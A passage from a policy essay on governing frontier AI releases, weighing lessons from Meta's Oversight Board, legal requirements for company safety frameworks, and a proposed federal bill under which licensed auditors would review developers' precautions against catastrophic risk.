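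Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can give outsiders the final say on some decisions for years. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost a developer billions. The board also usually acts after Meta has made its decision, when a mistake about a post is still fairly easy to correct. An AI company that copied the board's division of powers would let outsiders decide minor cases but only advise on the rules for releases, where binding authority matters more.

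The Oversight Board's practice of publishing its decisions is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that published decisions create precedents and are open to public criticism. A reviewer of AI releases could publish the reasons for a release and leave out the dangerous details. On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House accord, the board called for independent oversight in an open letter to AI developers, though it has an obvious interest in promoting its own approach.

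### What law could add

A law can apply to companies that would never copy a good review voluntarily. But fining companies for breaking their own frameworks, as California can, gives them a reason to promise less, and a framework that mostly says what a company "may" do is difficult to break. A law would work better if it listed the parts that every framework must contain, as the EU's Code of Practice largely does. The template's eight parts could be a starting point for that list.

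One federal bill, GAAIA, would go further than Illinois's audit law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that CAISI would license outside auditors and frontier developers would have to hire them. The auditors would judge whether a company had followed its own framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. If they found the precautions inadequate, they would recommend changes.

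By Transformer's reading of the text, though, the company would not have to follow that advice. One remedy, based on the rule for hospital ethics boards, would be to bar a developer from releasing a model while an auditor's finding of inadequate safeguards is unresolved. That would give private auditors a great deal of power, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal to CAISI or a court. A milder version would require the developer to publish the finding and its reply before the launch, so that customers such as Wren's hospital could decide whether to believe the reply.
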